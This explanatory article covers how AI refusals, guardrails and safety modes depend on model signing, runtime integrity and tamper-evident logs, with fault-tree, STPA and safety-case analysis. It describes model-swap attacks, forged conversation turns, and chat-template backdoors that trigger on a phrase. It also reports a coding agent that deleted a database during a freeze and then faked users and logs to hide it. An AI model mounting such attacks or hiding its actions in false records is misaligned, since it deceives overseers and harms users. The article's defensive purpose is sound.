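# How AI Safety Behaviours Depend on Model Signing, Runtime Integrity and Tamper-Evident Logs

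## The safety behaviours and the guarantees beneath them

A *safety behaviour* is something a deployed AI system does to prevent harm, such as refusing a dangerous request, switching into a more restricted mode, or checking that the instructions it reads are genuine. Developers train models for these behaviours and measure them before release. Whether the same behaviours occur in service depends on which model file the server loaded, whether anything altered it in memory, whether the filter around it was running, and whether the records are true. Engineers secure these conditions with tools that mostly predate language models, such as digital signatures, hardware checks and logs that expose tampering. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden weaknesses in AI systems, describes AI safety as "an emergent property of the deployment stack", meaning the model plus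 all the software and organisation around it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a laboratory supplier runs a chat assistant that answers questions about chemicals and can place orders. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the assistant should refuse, and the system should check the user's later requests more strictly.

Before a user sends a message, a server has loaded the model's *weights* from disk. Weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model replies, so a trained habit of refusing is stored in them. The first condition is therefore that the loaded weights are the same ones that were evaluated. A condition that must stay true for a safety behaviour to work is called a *security invariant*. In *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to American AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry in particular about the *model-swap attack*, in which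 an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones. Users are unlikely to notice if the poisoned model answers ordinary questions normally.

Next, the surrounding software assembles the *context*, which is everything the model reads before it answers. For a simple chatbot, that means the operator's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the conversation so far and the new question. An agent that uses tools reads far more. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on attacks that lie dormant in an agent's stored data, lists memories, plugins, tool descriptions, configuration files, the clipboard and summaries of earlier turns, among other things. The invariant here is *context integrity*, which means that the instructions, history and data came from their stated sources and nobody altered them. A forged earlier turn,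 in which a "supervisor" clears the user for restricted chemistry, might be enough to make the model provide a recipe it would otherwise refuse. A context-integrity check is the safety behaviour meant to catch the forgery before the model acts on it.

The model then computes its reply, in this case a refusal. For it to refuse as it did in testing, the running model and code must still be the ones the server checked at loading, and the machine must execute them correctly. Even if the weights are intact, a fault in the code that picks each next word can change the reply.

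The reply goes to a *guardrail*, a separate program or model that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Many systems also screen the question on its way in. The right guardrail has to run on every request, and the system has to act on its verdict, but neither happens automatically. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, reports intermittent failures of unsafe-topic detection in the company's guardrail product. Designers choose how a system handles requests during such a failure. It can *fail closed*, blocking or restricting operation when a required check fails or cannot be made, or *fail open*, letting the reply through unscreened.

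Here the guardrail works and flags the exchange, so a *mode controller* moves the session from normal to restricted. A *safety mode* is a named operating state with its own permissions. In restricted mode, the assistant can still talk but cannot order chemicals. Only an authorised component may change the mode, and the tools must enforce it. If the ordering tool never checks the mode, switching to restricted does not prevent the assistant from ordering chemicals.

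Last, the system writes a log entry with the time, the model version, the refusal, the guardrail's verdict and the new mode. The entry must be true and stay unaltered, and every relevant event must have one, which is called *completeness*. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes part of such a record in use at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After each response, Claude receives a short extra instruction and returns a brief assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look, and whether Claude refused. On one model, Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

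The method needs few extra resources because the model that held the conversation also assesses it, but for the same reason the result is weak evidence of that model's integrity. If someone swaps the weights, the answer and the account of the answer change together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards because they share a dependency. Anthropic sensibly uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

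### Three families of guarantee

Each behaviour in the example depends on an invariant, which usually depends on another. The refusal depends on the weights, the weights depend on the check at loading, and that check depends on a key being kept safe. This sequence is a *dependency chain*, which safety engineers represent in diagrams such as fault trees. The guarantees in the chain are of three kinds.

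*Provenance* is the record of where a model came from and what was done to it before it was loaded. *Runtime integrity* means that the model and code now running are the ones checked at loading. Its tools include remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which code is running. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked hardware protection of weights, code and data during use fourth in importance among the field's needs. *Audit logs* record what the system did, whether or not its integrity held, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes logging infrastructure for that reason.

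An article from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, argues that these protections should cover more than the weights file. Anything that can alter the system's output, including prompts, retrieval indexes and the code around the model, needs the same protection as the weights. That is the right test, though a demanding one. The supplier's system prompt, for example, may be a few hundred words long and change every week, and it can undo a refusal as surely as a new set of weights.

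### Hashes, signatures, authentication codes and trust roots

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. So if an attacker changes a single weight in the supplier's model file, its digest will no longer match the published one. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the published digest will pass the check.

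A *digital signature* closes that gap with a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. *Model signing* applies this to a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenSSF format, an open industry standard in which the signing program lists every file in the release with its hash and then signs the list. When the supplier's server checks a download, a swapped weights file fails the hash comparison, and an altered list fails the signature check.

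A *message authentication code* does a similar job with one secret key that both sides hold. For example, the mode controller computes a code over the command "enter restricted mode", and the ordering tool recomputes it with the same key before acting on the command. This is fast enough for components that exchange thousands of messages a second. But either holder of the key could have produced the code, so an outside auditor needs a signature to prove which of them sent the command.

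All of these checks depend on a key, and the key itself has to be verified. The chain of verification ends at a *trust root*, which is a key, device or organisation that people trust without further proof. In the example, the trust root might be the model developer's public key, which the supplier installed on its servers when it set them up. Anyone who steals the matching private key can sign a poisoned model that every server will accept.

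### Preventing a failure and revealing one

A signature check at loading can stop a swapped model from answering questions. A log cannot make a model refuse, but people need it to know whether the model refused.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, sort the mechanisms around an AI agent into four types. Preventive mechanisms, such as permission gates, act before an action takes place. Detective mechanisms, such as anomaly detection, work during or after it. Corrective mechanisms respond to what detection finds by rolling back a change or ending a session. Structural mechanisms, such as isolated execution environments, limit the agent whatever it attempts. They also ask for evidence that a claimed action really happened, which can be verified without relying on the agent's own account. They judged that a working layer of this kind would have fully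 prevented 40 of 52 publicly reported incidents. These judgements are counterfactual, and they offer the survey as evidence of a pattern rather than proof about each case.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing served models with reference hashes. An hourly comparison detects a swap only after the wrong model has been answering for up to an hour, whereas running the same comparison before loading prevents the swap.

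Detection also has to keep working through the attack it is meant to detect. A *tamper-evident log* makes later changes to its entries detectable but does not prevent them. The difficulty is old, and *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of individual AI decisions, cites work by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on audit records kept on an untrusted machine that an attacker may later take over.

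Operators can lose both prevention and detection without any attacker. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed. The company runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the guardrail's own records could not show that it was missing.

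Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only because the raw transcripts survived as a second record, which nobody had designed for that purpose. It ran another model over them, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from adversarial testing, which is fairly reassuring.

### Who or what breaks an invariant

*Outside attackers* get the most attention. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to tamper with AI systems, since they have the money, the skill and a history of similar operations. Terrorist groups might try cruder methods. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary cybercriminals are unlikely to try, because ransomware pays better.

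*Insiders* already have access that an outsider would have to steal. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok kept raising "white genocide" for a few hours, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said the change had circumvented its code review and promised new checks on what employees could modify. The new prompt produced this behaviour without any change to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives are even harder to guard against because they can often override the controls.

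*Careless operators* can cause failures without any motive. The biological-weapons flag is one example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another, which affected the model's context. In March 2026 the company shipped a change to its coding tool that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test.

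A *dishonest vendor* sells access to one model but serves another for some or all requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for detecting this fraud. It models a provider that answers each request with a cheaper substitute with probability ρ and with the advertised model otherwise. A small ρ still saves money, and it is hard for an auditor with a handful of test prompts to detect because most answers are genuine.

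Faulty hardware can flip a bit in memory and change a model weight without altering the file on disk. Faults in the software that runs the chips can do similar damage. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a compiler bug on one type of chip sometimes caused Claude's servers to discard the most probable next word. A signature on the model files would have verified throughout, and Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported.

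The log must also withstand *the AI agent itself* if the agent can write to it, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that concealed the deletion. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

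### Secure is not the same as safe

None of these guarantees makes a model well behaved. Google (2023) acknowledged in an early post on model signing that a signature gives users confidence in which model they have but cannot resolve every question about it. If a developer signs a model that never learned to refuse, the server will load that model and the log will accurately record its answers. If a backdoor entered the model during training, the developer signs it with the rest of the model.

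Safety tests reveal little about a system whose integrity is unknown. For anyone who relies on those tests, this is a worse problem than a secure system that behaves badly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The researchers found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers and examined three popular ones closely. Of 24 endpoints, each sold under the name of a particular model, 11 failed a *fingerprint* test, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers to chosen questions. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4, a much smaller open model. On endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the test wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

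Under one jailbreak attack, Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Anyone who had evaluated the model through a reseller would have reported it as considerably safer than it was. The fingerprint test had identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the researchers could not say what caused the gap. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes to remove this uncertainty by running the safety benchmark inside protected hardware and giving users signed proof, with each answer, that it came from the model the auditors tested.

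## Mapping what each safety behaviour relies on

Before anyone can protect the laboratory supplier's assistant, they need to know what could make it stop refusing. Engineers in older safety-critical industries answer questions like this by starting from the failure and working backwards. For a safety behaviour, the analysis has five steps:

1. State the behaviour as a claim that a test could show to be false.
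2. List the invariants the claim needs.
3. Trace each invariant down its dependency chain to a trust root.
4. Write down who could break each one, and whether anyone would notice.
5. Look for anything that several chains share.

The first step is to define the safety behaviour precisely, which is harder than it looks. "The assistant refuses dangerous requests" doesn't specify which requests, how often, or what counts as a refusal. A better version is "of 2,000 test requests for a nerve agent recipe, at most four produce a usable answer that reaches the user".

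*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) shows how much can depend on such definitions. The study tested filters that screen an AI agent's proposed actions, including language models acting as judges. One judge often sent cases to human review instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked if review counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing this definition reversed five of the study's conclusions, and which definition is right depends on whether a person is actually there to review the cases.

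AI companies are often vague at this step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

### A filled table

The supplier also claims that the ordering tool starts rejecting every order from a session within a second of the guardrail flagging it, and continues until a safety officer clears the session. It further claims that the model never reads an earlier turn that someone altered after the conversation service stored it.

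Suppose the supplier keeps its safety policy in one place, the *policy store*. The system prompt, the guardrail's list of banned topics, the rules for changing mode and the list of trusted message sources all come from there. This design is reasonable because staff can update everything at once and the components cannot end up following different versions of the policy.

| Behaviour | What must hold | Where the chain ends | Who could break it | Would anyone notice? |
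|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The server loaded the evaluated weights | The developer's signing key | A thief who has the key | Only by comparing the file with a hash kept elsewhere |
| Refusal | The guardrail screens every reply | The deployment account | An operator who sets the wrong flag | Only if another component counts replies and verdicts |
| Refusal | Model and guardrail follow the approved policy | The policy store | Anyone who can edit the store | Probably not, since both run normally on the altered policy |
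| Mode change | Only the mode controller can send a mode command | The secret key it shares with the ordering tool | Anyone who reads the key on either machine | No, a forged command passes the check |
| Mode change | The ordering tool checks the mode before each order | The deployment account | A programmer who ships a version without the check | Yes, if someone places a test order in restricted mode |
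| Mode change | The rules for restricting a session are the approved ones | The policy store | Anyone who can edit the store | Only if the number of restrictions drops sharply |
| Context check | Every stored turn carries a valid authentication code | The conversation service's secret key | A thief who has the key | No, a forged turn passes the check |
| Context check | The check runs before the model reads the turn | The deployment account | An operator who turns it off to fix a fault | Yes, if someone plants a forged turn as a test |
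| Context check | The list of trusted sources is the approved one | The policy store | Anyone who can edit the store | Only by comparing the list with a signed copy |

The refusal, the mode change and the context check all rely on the policy store and the deployment account, so one stolen password could defeat all three, even if they were designed as separate protections. The supplier can also use the last column as a list of tests, in which its engineers deliberately break an invariant and check who detects it.

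The first row assumes that the supplier runs the model itself. Many companies rent one instead, and then the chain ends with the vendor. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a vendor can update its model without notice, so the customer cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. Yang ran into this problem while collecting data. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, completed 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in each response naming the model that had served it.

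### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its causes. The branches meet at an OR gate if any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate if all of them have to occur together. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) describe the usual purpose as finding what can go wrong, and extend the method so that the same tree can help explain why something did go wrong.

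For the refusal, the unwanted event is that a harmful answer reaches the user. The model has to produce the answer *and* the guardrail has to let it through, so the top of the tree is an AND gate. Call the model's own mistakes M, the guardrail's own mistakes G, and an attacker's control of the policy store S. The model fails if M or S occurs, and the guardrail fails if G or S occurs. The whole tree is then:

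(M or S) and (G or S) = S or (M and G)

A *cut set* is a combination of faults that is enough to cause the unwanted event. It is *minimal* if removing any fault would make it insufficient. Here M and S together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because S alone is enough. The minimal cut sets are {S} and {M, G}. A single failure can therefore cause the event, even though the diagram has an AND gate at the top and seems to require two.

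Cut sets with a single fault have caused some very expensive accidents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) cites two. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both accidents began with one change released through a trusted channel, without an attacker, and a policy store is also a trusted channel.

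### Why a better guardrail barely helps

To illustrate how much the shared store matters, suppose the model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests and the guardrail misses 10% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, 0.2% of harmful requests succeed (0.02 × 0.10).

Now suppose that an attacker controls the policy store with probability q = 0.5%, and that both layers fail completely when this happens. The rate becomes:

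(1 − q)(0.02)(0.10) + q = 0.995 × 0.002 + 0.005 ≈ 0.70%

The supplier could respond in several ways:

| Change | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70% |
| Guardrail misses 5% instead of 10% | 0.60% |
| Guardrail misses nothing while the store is sound | 0.50% |
| Attacker controls the store half as often | 0.45% |
| Model and guardrail use separate stores, each at 0.5% and independent | 0.26% |

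The guardrail's miss rate affects only the first term of the sum, about 0.2%, so halving the miss rate removes about 0.1 percentage points and leaves the 0.5% from the store. Even a perfect guardrail cannot bring the total below q, because during an attack it enforces the wrong policy. Separate stores help most because an attacker then has to compromise both, or compromise one and wait for the other layer to fail. This benefit disappears if the same administrator account can open both stores.

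The average of 0.70% also does not show how the failures cluster. If q is a share of time, 0.5% is about 44 hours a year, during which every harmful request succeeds. An attacker who had taken control of the store would presumably send their requests during those hours, so the true rate could be much higher. However, assuming that the model fails completely is pessimistic, because its trained refusals are in its weights and some would probably survive a bad system prompt.

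### Layers that fail together without sharing a part

The 0.2% for a sound store also assumes independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defence but "nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. The paper examines whether real alignment techniques share failure modes. If they do, that figure means very little.

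Yang measured the effect on 560 agent actions that a filter should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, nearly five times the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing one of the judges with a layer of 174 hand-written text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected with independent errors.

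Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from DeepSeek shared its misses with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as strongly as Anthropic's judges shared theirs with each other. Yang cites older work by Eckhardt and Lee, which showed that separately written programs will fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, so the judges need not have anything in common to miss the same cases. A dependency table cannot show this coupling, so someone has to measure it in the assembled stack.

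The same data include a real example similar to the halved guardrail. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's own misses by 20%, but it caught nothing new when added to a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught those cases.

Text patterns are still not a good guardrail on their own. They missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and identity-management cases that the standard rules did not cover. Yang found no detectable correlation, but this does not prove independence. The study also had no attacker adapting to the filters, and someone who knows the patterns can write something that avoids them.

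Reliability engineers often summarise coupling with the *beta factor*, the probability that a failure in one channel has a cause that also makes the others fail. In the supplier's case, the model fails about 2.5% of the time, and the store causes a fifth of those failures.

### Hazards in which nothing breaks

Suppose a user places an order, and the ordering tool checks the mode, finds it normal and starts processing. A moment later the guardrail flags the conversation and the mode controller restricts the session, but the order still ships. Every component worked as specified, so a fault tree built from component failures would not include this event.

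*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that work as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. The third stage is to identify how each command could be unsafe, and the fourth is to identify the circumstances that would make it so.

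The third stage asks the same four things of every command. For "restrict this session", the answers might be:

- **Missing:** the guardrail flags the session, but the controller never sends the command.
- **Harmful when given:** the restriction cuts off a chemist who is asking how to neutralise a spill.
- **Badly timed:** the command arrives after the tool has accepted the order.
- **Wrong duration:** the restriction lapses when the user reconnects.

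The security variant, STPA-Sec, adds an adversary to the analysis. The analyst asks who could forge, delay or suppress each command or the feedback behind it. An attacker might flood the guardrail with traffic so that its flags arrive too late to stop the order, even though no key has leaked and no file has changed.

Interaction faults of this sort occur in practice. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences against poisoned memories in AI agents, first one at a time and then stacked. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, a component that reorders search results lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. They noticed because it crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Tetteh and colleagues used STPA to examine an AI tool that drafts safety analyses. The hazards they identified included an unlogged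 model call, documents that came from different model versions, and governing instructions that changed between runs.

The case for the method is plausible but thin. Mylius reports that two engineers in a pilot at Google, working part-time for five months, found defects, and that fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For frontier AI, Mylius compares STPA with the unstructured workshops companies now use, a weak baseline. A careful analyst who thinks of the late restriction can add it to a fault tree, but STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing.

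### Assurance cases and defeaters

Tables and trees show what could fail. An *assurance case* is the argument that the system is good enough despite these possible failures, and it is called a *safety case* when the subject is safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. An assurance case usually has a top claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence at the bottom, and an explicit argument for each step in between.

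The supplier's top claim might be that at most 0.2% of nerve agent requests succeed in service. The claims supporting it would come from the table, such as "model and guardrail follow the approved policy", with access records as evidence. The case should also state its assumptions, for example that nobody outside the safety team can edit the store.

A *defeater* is a doubt that would undercut part of the argument, such as "two contractors still have edit access" or "the tests used an old copy of the policy". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, follow a strict rule that an unresolved defeater leaves its claim, and every claim above it in the argument, unsupported. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning and underlying assumption for each defeater, especially if it is dismissed, so that a reviewer can reopen the question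 if circumstances change.

#### Confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. They assumed the parts were independent and multiplied their probabilities, so 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach this level for claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

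The product can be too low here. If the same competent team is responsible for all seven parts, the parts tend to all hold or all fail, which raises the chance that all of them hold. Among stacked safeguards, such correlation is harmful because it raises the chance that they all fail at once. A more thorough analysis also gives a lower product, because every extra claim with any doubt attached reduces it.

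#### Unstated assumptions

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the outside review that cited CrowdStrike. The reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" in the argument meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Without that boundary, nobody can list the system's invariants. The reviewers also found defeaters that DeepMind had acknowledged but not resolved. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

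Assumptions also get lost between teams. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. At the supplier, the safety team might assume that the policy cannot change while the system is running, while the security team permits emergency edits at night. Each argument could be sound by itself. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore includes checking whether AI and infrastructure cases make compatible assumptions.

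*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attack on the assurance infrastructure can itself lead to harm. If someone can edit the supplier's test results, the database that holds them belongs in the dependency table. It also asks analysts to list the simplifications a case relies on and to justify each as true enough for the decision. The assumption that the model and the guardrail are independent should be on that list.

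#### Passing guarantees between components

The supplier did not train its model, so it needs the developer's evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company in the same position and concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model alone, which frontier developers do not currently provide.

Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable format for such evidence. Each claim includes the hash of the model or dataset it describes, along with the metric, the result, the evidence and the test conditions. Rules determine what happens to a claim when someone transforms a component or combines it with another. A *dependency rule* can make one claim conditional on another, for example by counting a refusal rate only if the signature check on the weights has passed.

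The hard part is choosing valid rules. In Zhao's example, merging 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate gives a collection that is 92% accurate, the weighted average. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the lower score as a conservative estimate. But if both models must be right and they fail on different inputs, the true figure could be as low as 0.4. The proposal has one illustrative case study, a chatbot, and no evidence yet from a deployed system.

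### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody knows whether an attacker controls the supplier's policy store 0.5% of the time, so a sceptic can object that the whole calculation presents a guess as a precise number. This objection is especially strong for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose when to act and learn from what they see. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to give point estimates because the inputs were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. *Defeater Cards* warns that confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour.

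The objection holds for the numerical probabilities, but an analyst can find the cut sets by hand without them. For example, {S} is a minimal cut set whatever the value of q. Sorting the cut sets by size puts single faults at the top, and the table then shows who could cause each one and whether anyone would notice, which is usually enough to decide what to fix first.

Rough numbers can still help us judge how large q would have to be to matter. The store becomes the larger source of harm once q exceeds about 0.2%, or roughly 17 hours a year. If the supplier checks the store against a signed copy once a week, an intrusion at a random moment would go unnoticed for three and a half days on average. One intrusion a year is therefore enough to make the store the larger source of harm, and checking it every hour would do more good than improving the guardrail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues similarly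 found their own figures hard to defend, but found the process of producing them useful for improving the case.

Counting faults understates the risk when one person can cause several of them. For example, whoever holds the deployment account can cause both faults in the cut set of size two that consists of swapping the weights and disabling the guardrail. That person can replace the developer's public key on the servers, load a poisoned model signed with their own key, and switch off the guardrail. The analyst should therefore go through the cut sets again for each person and account in the table, and count everything that one of them could do alone as a single fault.

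## Signing a model and checking it before loading

The first invariant in the supplier's table is that the server loaded the evaluated weights. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format, lets the supplier compare the files on its disk with the ones the developer released. This comparison protects users only if the supplier knows whose signature to expect and the server refuses to load a model that fails the check.

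### From a folder of files to a signature

A language model usually arrives as a folder, with a few very large weights files and a number of small files that tell the software how to use them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how a developer signs such a folder:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a *manifest*.
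3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It packs the manifest, the signature and whatever a stranger needs to check them, such as a certificate, into one small file.
5. The developer publishes that file next to the model.

Signing does not change the model files, so the method works with any file format. If the developer signed each file separately instead, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Listing a separate hash for each file is still useful because computers can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

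To verify the model, the supplier's server checks that the signature comes from the expected signer, then checks the hashes. Red Hat demonstrated this on IBM's Granite 3.2 model by signing it, deleting a configuration file and running the check again. The check failed even though the weights were intact.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model's signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for deployment, or uses it to train another model. CoSAI adds a check immediately before the server loads the files into memory. The supplier should care most about this last check, because a downloaded copy may sit on a disk for months, where a contractor or an intruder could replace it. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds, which is tolerable when a server starts. The check cannot detect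 changes made in memory after loading.

Developers should also sign early. If they sign only at publication, an insider can alter the weights between training and publication, and the signature will cover the altered files.

### Choosing a key

OMS accepts several kinds of key, and they differ mainly in how much work they create and whom the user has to trust.

A *bare key* is a key pair with no name or expiry date attached. It is easy to create and works without an internet connection, so it suits a company that moves models between its own machines. But if someone steals the private key, staff have to replace the public key on every server.

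A certificate authority issues an *organisation's certificate* to vouch that a public key belongs to a named company. Large companies often have such certificates already, along with staff and hardware to protect the keys. NVIDIA signs its models this way. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the web service of the catalogue that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both the certificate and the models, so a careful user would save the certificate once and confirm it through a separate channel.

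*Sigstore* is a public service and a set of open-source tools for signing software without long-lived keys. *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to sign models with it. The developer or the automated training job proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public tamper-evident log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

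Google recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore's log also helps against rogue insiders, since a company can search it for signatures it never authorised. The log does not prevent a false release, and it reveals one only if somebody checks it.

Sigstore also has drawbacks. It adds the account provider and Sigstore itself to the trust root, and a public log entry may disclose that a company has signed something it has not yet announced. Maruseac and colleagues note that companies can run a private Sigstore instance, which would avoid the disclosure but lose outside scrutiny.

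### What the signature has to cover

A refusal that the developer measured in testing carries over to the supplier's system only if everything that shaped it carries over too.

| Component | What it does | How a change could weaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model replies | A retrained copy may have lost the habit of refusing |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model reads | Markers that separate instructions from user text may no longer match the training |
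| Chat template | Formats the conversation and marks who wrote what | It can add instructions that the user never sees |
| Configuration | Tells the software how to build and run the model | It can point to different code or change how the model picks words |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights to an existing model | It can remove refusals while the base model's files stay intact |
| Guardrail model | Screens questions and answers | An altered or outdated copy may pass harmful answers |

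Even a model's configuration file can cause hostile code to run. In November 2026, someone uploaded a fake Llama model to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, with a configuration file that pointed to hostile code. If the user had allowed code from the repository to run, the hostile code ran before the software read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

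The developer's signature normally covers the weights, tokenizer, template and configuration. The guardrail model and an adapter from another publisher have their own signatures or none. Each part could pass its own check even if nobody has tested the combination the supplier runs. The supplier should therefore write a manifest for the whole deployment, including the system prompt, and sign it once the deployment passes the supplier's own refusal tests.

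A model's original signature can't verify a compressed copy, because the copy has a different hash. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and other people convert these into smaller files, often in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template together. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files in April 2026 and found that people redistribute these files without signatures or any record of who handled them. The supplier can compress a signed original itself or trust whoever did the conversion, but either way it should run its refusal tests on the compressed copy.

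### Changing behaviour without touching the weights

Chat templates deserve particular attention because they are programs. Every time a user sends a message, the template turns the conversation into the model's input text, and it can add text of its own.

Fogel and colleagues found that a model with a hostile template could behave normally until a user typed an ordinary phrase, such as a request to answer precisely. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90% to 15%, but the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The same kind of template took over AI agents in 61% and 69% of cases for two models and in 19% for another. One defence reduced the attacks on one model, but it also stopped that model from completing any legitimate tasks. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files.

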